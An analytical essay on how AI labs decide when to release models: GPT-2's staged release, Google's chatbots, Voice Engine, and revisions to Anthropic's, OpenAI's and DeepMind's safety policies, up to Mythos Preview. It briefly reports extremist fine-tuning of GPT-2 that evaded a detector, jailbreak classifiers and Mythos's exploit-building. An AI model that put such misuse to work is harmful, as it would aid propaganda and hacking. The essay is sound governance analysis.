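Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible people found the model's news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the opening sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 online survey-takers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain converted the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355M version averaged 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the 1.5B version 6.91. The small increase from the 774M version to the 1.5B version made OpenAI "more inclined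 to release" the largest version.

The final increase was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Nineteen of the largest version's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M version. Someone running a propaganda campaign can discard the weak stories, so the best ones may matter more than the average.

The increase also depends on the starting point. It was 0.19 points over the 774M version but 0.84 over the 355M version, the largest one public until August. Each stage raises the baseline for the next, so small marginal risks can add up within a single staged release.

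The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism had less reassuring results. Its researchers collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. They had each copy continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and produced about 50 texts per ideology. The keywords and topics in these texts mostly fit the ideology of their source, with lapses such as a right-wing text that briefly attacked Christianity. An existing detector, Grover, correctly classified nearly all human writing but caught only a small share of the synthetic propaganda.

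OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan, and this finding looks like the kind it might have meant. OpenAI released the model anyway. The release was defensible, since anyone could already retrain the 774M version in the same way, but a reader of the August announcement could not have predicted how OpenAI would treat the result.

In August OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The one it released in November detected about 95% of text from the 1.5B version, so OpenAI would have failed to meet the August figure if it had been a release condition. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and a detector is wrong about 5% of posts of each kind. It catches 950 of the machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written.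 At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and only 99 human ones. OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and data about how accounts behave.

### Waiting for misuse

The last piece of evidence was that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public websites and forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The talk had declined by May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

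Only a few research partners outside OpenAI had the 1.5B version yet, so the public could not have misused it. The observation was about the smaller versions, and the 774M version had been public for only eleven weeks. OpenAI could still learn something from it about the largest version, but only if its staff would have noticed misuse and if people would use a more capable model much as they had used the smaller ones.

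Let m be the probability that someone is misusing the released version, and d the probability that the lab notices if so. After the lab looks and finds nothing, the probability of misuse becomes

m(1 − d)/(1 − md)

With an invented m of 0.3, a lab that would notice misuse 90% of the time and sees none can lower its estimate to about 4%, while one that would notice it 20% of the time can lower its estimate only to about 26%. OpenAI's d was probably high for amateurs, who discuss their plans in public, and low for governments and skilled criminals. Its staff wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that such groups might be working on misuse unseen. OpenAI also couldn't see what people were asking the model to write, because it had published the weights.

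OpenAI also expected text generators to attract more misuse as their output became more coherent. If that is right, spammers may have ignored the 774M version because it wasn't good enough to be worth using, in which case their lack of interest is weak evidence of how they would treat a better model.

A lack of observed misuse isn't enough on its own as a condition for release. Observed misuse is more useful as a reason to stop. A lab could promise to halt a staged release if misuse of the current version passes a stated level, and separately require tests of the version it hasn't released. OpenAI's August statement resembled the promise to halt, but it didn't specify a level of misuse.

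### Other people's copies

Withholding GPT-2 could delay misuse only while nobody else published an equivalent. Several organisations helped by limiting their own releases. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule, though it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. The senior OpenAI interviewee attributed Nvidia's decision to withhold the weights to fear of bad publicity.

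In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5B version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using roughly $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that labs with more dangerous models would later need to be able to take their time before release, and that he could damage that norm while it was still forming. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so keeping it private prevented little direct harm.

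An appeal to norms worked on one student who was willing to listen, but it couldn't persuade everyone. On August 22, two days after OpenAI released the 774M version, a group at Brown University published a 1.5B replica with its weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in their post, *OpenGPT-2*, that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have replicated it for under $10,000. In September Salesforce published a 1.6B model that gave users more control over what it wrote. The Grover team, which had built a news-writing model as well as the detector, then released the largest version of that model too, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

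Google supplied much of the computing for these efforts to copy GPT-2. It rented out its own AI chips and wanted researchers to show what the chips could do, so it had a commercial reason to help despite having no view on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Gokaslan said Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had "continued with our original staged release plan" to give the community a complete test case. The senior interviewee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release. Both accounts can be true, since a lab can find it easier to follow its schedule once similar models are available. But the public statement made the plan sound more independent of other developers than it was, and the "original" plan dated only from May.

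Shevlane calls the episode a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model out of malicious users' hands for four to seven months. Nobody has shown that this delay prevented any harm. Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). The essay compared forecasting AI risks to betting on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

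A leak can also end a staged release before the developer makes its next decision. Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

### Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They withheld its weights, citing unfinished work on safety and bias, and wrote that they might make the model available "in the coming months". Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and again kept it in-house apart from limited demonstrations. The researchers had given a reason and a vague date, but no standard for judging when the safety work was finished.

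Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Android Authority noted that a good chatbot might rival ChatGPT but take business from Google's search advertising. As long as that loss was the main effect of a release, waiting was both cautious and profitable, so outsiders couldn't tell how much Google's caution mattered to the decision.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, Google executives were still publicly cautious about new AI features, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), but the New York Times had learned that the company regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI products. The company also brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into AI strategy meetings, Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders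 Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who checked that technology was fair and ethical to approve products more quickly, and product teams would find ways to conduct some reviews themselves. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6 and opened it on March 21 to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list.

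Google may have improved its safeguards during those months, and the presentation doesn't show which tests Bard had to pass. According to the newspaper, Google said in the presentation that it would accept more risk. If it had been relying on the argument that Bard would add little risk because the public already had a comparable chatbot in ChatGPT, it would have said that the risk had fallen. Google's incentives had also changed. Releasing a chatbot already threatened its main business, and after ChatGPT, failing to release one did too.

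### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, which OpenAI developed in late 2022, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers from that November, both with preset voices based on professional actors. OpenAI withheld only the ability to copy a voice of the customer's choosing, which it tested with a small group of partners.

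In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI said it would decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale" after tests and discussions with the public. It believed any broad deployment of synthetic voices should include two safeguards: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

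OpenAI's statement about synthetic voice technology is closer to a release condition than anything it wrote about GPT-2, because an outsider can check whether a product verifies speakers. The statement also covered the technology in general, so OpenAI could not avoid it by releasing the same ability under another name. But OpenAI only said what it believed should happen. It did not promise to release the model once both safeguards existed, and it did not define how similar a voice had to be to count as too similar.

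OpenAI kept Voice Engine restricted even though competitors already sold voice cloning when it previewed the model. It could have argued that its own release would add little to the risk. Fortune (2024) reported that a number of startups were selling the technology, some of it open to the public, while authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden. In June, OpenAI announced that its newer model GPT-4o would also speak only in preset voices. More than a year after the preview, BGR reported that Voice Engine was still unreleased. The Decoder thought GPT-4o had replaced it, and reported that developers using OpenAI's latest voice models still couldn't clone anyone's voice.

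Access has widened since, but only to selected customers. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices" for customers OpenAI called eligible. In October 2026, organisations still had to apply through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's instructions for developers require a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice in the sample must match that recording. This closely resembles the speaker check OpenAI described in 2024. The instructions don't mention a no-go list, although OpenAI may have one.

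Any developer can now create a new voice from a written description, without a consent recording. OpenAI tells developers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. Describing a voice is a much cruder way to copy someone than uploading a sample, but the product is open to everyone, so it matters more whether the no-go list of voices exists.

OpenAI's restriction on voice cloning shows that a lab can hold a capability back for over two years while others sell it. The restriction probably cost OpenAI little, because it could earn money from the same technology through preset voices and had no large business that depended on cloning. Google had far more to lose by waiting in early 2023.

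### What a written condition would have changed

Nobody can show whether OpenAI met or broke a release condition when it released GPT-2 in November. If OpenAI had promised in August to wait for a detector that was 99.9% accurate, it would have had to keep withholding the model or publicly explain why the standard no longer mattered. It could have pointed out that the Brown replica and Salesforce's model had removed most of the benefit of waiting. If the condition had included an exception for equivalent models that anyone can download, OpenAI could still have released GPT-2 on the same day, and outsiders could have checked the reason.

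Google could accept more or less risk without amending any public promise, and the public learned that it had changed its position from a presentation obtained by a newspaper. A written release condition might not have stopped Bard, but it would have forced Google either to show that the chatbot met the old standard or to announce a new one while its executives were still presenting the company as cautious.

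In 2024 OpenAI named two safeguards for synthetic voices, so an outsider can check a 2026 product against that statement and find one safeguard in place and the other unaccounted for. But OpenAI never said what would be enough for general release, so it can also keep the restriction indefinitely without explaining why. That hurts people who have a good use for the technology. During the preview, doctors used a recording from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

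## How have labs rewritten their own rules for release?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Google kept its chatbots in-house, neither company had published rules for dangerous models. Anthropic published its rules in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These rules, called frontier safety policies, work like release conditions for models that don't exist yet, but the labs can rewrite them. Anthropic has rewritten its policy eight times and has dropped its central promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

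### Anthropic's fixed levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

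The table shows what Anthropic required of itself before releasing a model that had crossed a capability threshold.

| Version | In effect from | Requirement before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | The safeguards listed for the model's safety level, or a pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Safeguards that meet a stated standard, or no training or deployment |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | The same, with more thresholds |
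| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | The same, but ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Protections like ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, and executives' approval based on a risk assessment |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2 to July 8, 2026 | The same, with some thresholds reworded |

The first version also required Anthropic to run a full round of tests every three months and leave a wide buffer between the model it tested and the threshold. An auditor could have checked these rules, and in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken some of them. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. It had also replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had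 made its models much less safe.

Version 2.0, released at the same time, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic made the first change because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of well, and the second because nobody knew how to measure the buffer with confidence. Still, the company relaxed both requirements after missing them.

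The larger change in version 2.0 was to the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, whereas the first version had specified tests in advance. This is stricter in that a model can no longer pass just because nobody thought to test for a new danger. But outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether an argument is good enough than to compare a score with a published limit. Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards as outcomes to achieve rather than a list of particular measures. It retained its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

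Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below, so the tests for levels above ASL-3 could stay undefined for longer.

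Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

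### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

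Version 2.1 required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for a model that could substantially help a state programme develop new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic still recommended that the industry use much stronger safeguards at a similar threshold, strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. But Anthropic itself planned to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers about the threat. Anthropic could now sell a model it would once have had to hold back, with roughly the safeguards already in place.

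Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. It does not have to publish a new Risk Report for each release. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

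The Roadmap goals are voluntary but have had some effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and judged the result itself. The old policy, by contrast, was designed to impose requirements whether or not the company expected to meet them.

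Anthropic said it rewrote its rules partly because the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous, and it added that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. It also said governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

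Anthropic's third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set easily achieved safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Only one of these reasons, the ambiguity of the tests, concerns evidence about harm. The other two concern what Anthropic could achieve while governments and competitors did little. They may justify a different policy, but they don't show that a model past the old thresholds would be any safer to release. Anthropic's models were also getting closer to those thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this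 threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

### Was the pause a promise?

The news outlet Semafor reported the rewrite under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member said the company was moving away from binding itself in advance.

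People disagree about whether Anthropic had ever made a binding commitment. Staff who defended the rewrite pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. They said the policy was meant to make Anthropic build safeguards faster and to give lawmakers something to copy. They had never much hoped that it would lead to a voluntary pause.

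They also thought rigid rules had worked badly. The effort to reach ASL-3 produced better defences against jailbreaks, because it gave many departments a shared goal with a deadline. But it drew security staff towards a few highly visible measures, perhaps at the expense of routine work. The next level was so demanding that Anthropic would probably have had to pause for years to reach it. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work or hope that the models were still far from the threshold, and neither did much to reduce risk.

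A rule with such drastic consequences can also distort the judgment that triggers it. If a lab must stop work for two years when its experts decide that a model has crossed a threshold, the experts have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't when the evidence is ambiguous. They can be candid if the lab would only have to publish a longer report. Anthropic's defenders have a good argument here, but it also implies that the lab shouldn't have been judging its own models.

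Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, sometimes using the same image of the mast. Some people had made career decisions because of it. The critics had expected the company to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the duty to stop. They argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when rivals did, it could have said so in the first version. Some said that a promise the company could amend at any time had never been a commitment.

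The wording of version 2.2 supports the critics' view of what Anthropic had led people to expect. Few readers would guess that a "public commitment" not to deploy dangerous models would lapse because governments were slow to act. The critics are also right that the promise was weak by Schelling's standards, since only Anthropic could enforce it and Anthropic wanted to waive it. But even a promise that a lab can waive may change what the lab does while the promise is in force, and Anthropic credits the policy with the classifiers it built for ASL-3.

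Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, harshly criticized the policy's substance in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He described the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He reported that some people now considered the labs' safety promises worthless. GovAI was more sympathetic, preferring a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes commitments it won't follow.

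Announcing the change had advantages over breaking the promise silently. Employees could object or leave, legislators could stop relying on the old policy, and anyone could compare the two texts. If Anthropic had kept the promise on paper and declared that each new model fell just short of the threshold, outsiders would have found it very hard to show that anything had changed. But announcing the change doesn't restore what people had given up because they believed the promise.

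### What the later edits changed

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months. The April 29 revision, version 3.2, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, more say over external review. The other three revisions each reworded a threshold.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 had set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' output, and others took it to mean doubling the pace at which AI itself improves. Anthropic chose the second meaning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates it with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling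 the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Researchers could become twice as productive well before progress reached that pace, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. The edit therefore ruled out the interpretation of the threshold that a model would probably have met sooner. Anthropic described the edit as mostly a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it measured the threshold.

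In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the same threshold again. It decided that a doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't count if AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The threshold also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the speed-up, and that even faster progress seem likely to follow. The test is broad in one respect, because a doubling that Anthropic expects can count as well as one it has observed.

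In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. From May 26, a model had to be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred, in a well-funded team's work from design to use. This requires a much more capable model, but Anthropic also lowered the level of harm, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. The new threshold could therefore cover some models that the old one didn't, and exclude some that it did.

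### Edits before launches

Several edits came shortly before Anthropic launched an important model.

| Version | Next launch | Days between | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 22, 2024 | 7 | Replaced preset tests with an affirmative case |
| 2.2 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 8 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.1 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | 5 | Defined the AI research threshold |
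| 3.3 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 14 | Rewrote the threshold for new weapons |

This looks suspicious, but Anthropic both launches models and edits its policy often, so some edits will fall just before a launch by chance. If launches come at random, on average every g days, the chance that at least one follows within w days of an edit is

1 − e^(−w/g)

From Opus 4 to Fable 5, Anthropic launched a model about every six weeks, so the chance of an edit falling within two weeks of a launch is about 28% (g = 42, w = 14). Before Opus 4 it launched one about every three months, and the chance is about 14% (g = 90). Three of the eight edits came in the slower period and five in the faster one, so the expected number within two weeks of a launch is 3 × 0.14 + 5 × 0.28, or about 1.8. The chance of three or more is about 27%, and the chance of four or more is about 9%.

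Four edits inside the two-week window are therefore somewhat more than chance would predict, but eight edits in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The two-week window also exaggerates the pattern, because it is just wide enough to include version 3.3. The most important edit, version 3.0, came six weeks before Mythos Preview, outside the window.

Even a clear pattern of rule changes around launches would have an innocent explanation. Staff preparing a launch have to apply the policy to a real model, which is when they discover that a threshold is ambiguous or a requirement makes no sense. They would then fix the wording before publishing their assessment. A lab under pressure to release would edit its policy at the same time. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know whether the model could have met the old wording, and whether the staff who drafted the new wording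 had already seen the model's test results.

Version 2.2 deserves the most scrutiny on this basis. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. The argument about insiders may be correct, and outsiders can assess it on its merits. But Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of lowering the standard to fit what its security team had managed to build.

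The 2026 threshold edits had less effect on what Anthropic could release, because version 3.0 had already removed most of the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can still publish an edit on the day it takes effect.

### Crossing a threshold under the new policy

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the recent changes to the policy and covers its models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the reworded research threshold. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that Anthropic's figures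 implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

When a figure is that close to the threshold, small differences in definition can decide the outcome. Anthropic had settled one of those differences a week before it assessed its models. That doesn't mean it chose the wording to get a particular answer, and METR, which had access to private data, did not treat the answer as obvious.

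On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met the threshold. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model itself probably fell short. The two statements can both be true because the threshold now covers expected progress across models. But much of the evidence for Anthropic's forecast is confidential, so readers can't check it.

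Anthropic's plans for this threshold require it to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Apart from the clauses about competitors, nothing in version 3.4 requires it to stop releasing models. Yet on November 30 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

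In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. The company's pause on releases gives some support to those who defended version 3.0, because it shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and version 3.4, which it still listed as current on December 2, has no test for when to do so.

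### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has always allowed the company to release a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI has changed how it decides whether they are. Under the beta version of December 2023, it rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower in every area, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

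Before OpenAI could release a model capable of giving attackers a high level of help with hacking, it had to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to medium on a scale it had already published. The ratings involved judgment, but outsiders could compare the evidence with the published description of medium risk.

In Version 2, of April 2025, OpenAI dropped the rating after safeguards and now rates only a model's capability, as High or Critical. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI applied this standard to GPT-6 Astra. The framework describes the kinds of evidence that might show safeguards are sufficient, but sets no fixed limit on the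 remaining risk.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the areas that could hold up a release and chose to handle it through other policies. It added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 2 came out on April 15, 2025, and OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini under it the next day, a shorter gap than any of Anthropic's. OpenAI judged that neither model reached High in any area, so the new rule on safeguards didn't determine whether it could release them. It first applied the High safeguards that July, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution against biological misuse. It began another rewrite in August 2026.

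Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework became more definite over its first three versions. The first, published in May 2024, described capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, but mostly set out what the company intended to do once it had developed its tests. The February 2025 version added a procedure for models that reached a level relevant to misuse. Staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available.

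In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses and added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. As in the later versions of the other two policies, a release depends on whether an internal group finds an argument adequate. Google never promised a fixed list of safeguards, so it has had less to retract than Anthropic.

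## How did Anthropic go from withholding Mythos to releasing Fable?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from general use. It released Claude Fable 5, which runs on a comparable model, 63 days later. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction on Mythos, so it did not say how the restriction should end. The only release condition was in Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic alone decided when it had been met.

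### The April restriction

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. It was Anthropic's first such review. Tests then showed that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had since repaired, into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

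Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model, states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It covered hacking, its main reason for withholding the model, in a separate chapter.

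Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's condition for release on the day of the announcement. Anthropic's "eventual goal" was to let its users deploy Mythos-class models safely and at scale, but it wrote that it first had to make "progress" on safeguards, against hacking and other dangers, that would catch the most harmful responses and stop them. It planned to launch the safeguards first with an upcoming Opus model, which would pose less risk.

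The condition did not specify how much progress was enough. It also left out Anthropic's stated reason for sharing the model with selected partners, which was to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic could meet the condition while most of the flaws its partners had found were still unfixed.

### Danger, publicity or scarce computing capacity

Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was probably justified in this case. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that Anthropic was promoting a powerful model that people couldn't evaluate for themselves.

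A few outsiders could evaluate Mythos. The British government's AI Security Institute judged it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On June 11, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the broadest check on how large that improvement was, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI considered finding software flaws separately from building exploits for them, because an attacker needs to do both.

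For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributed part of this disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

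The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

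These findings support the restriction more than Anthropic's plan for using the time. It makes sense to keep attackers away from a model that reliably builds exploits. But if older models could already find most of the flaws, defenders needed money and staff at least as much as private access to Mythos Preview.

Scarce computing capacity is another possible explanation for the restriction. Mythos Preview cost its partners more than $20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $100 per million of output, and a model that expensive may have been hard to offer to everyone. Anthropic was still short of capacity in June, when it rationed Fable among subscribers. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview widely in April, it would have given up little by withholding the model.

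A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the form of the restriction, however. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos by price or quota, as it did with Fable. Instead, it chose partners who maintain important software and limited them by contract to cybersecurity work. The jump in ability was also real, regardless of any publicity from the announcement. Anthropic may still have had mixed motives, since a company can have a sound safety reason for a decision that also saves computing power and makes it look good.

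### The trial on Opus

Anthropic carried out the promised trial by releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 with new safeguards that detected and blocked requests for prohibited or high-risk hacking. During training, it had also experimented with making the model worse at hacking specifically. It said that what it learned from the safeguards in real use would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models.

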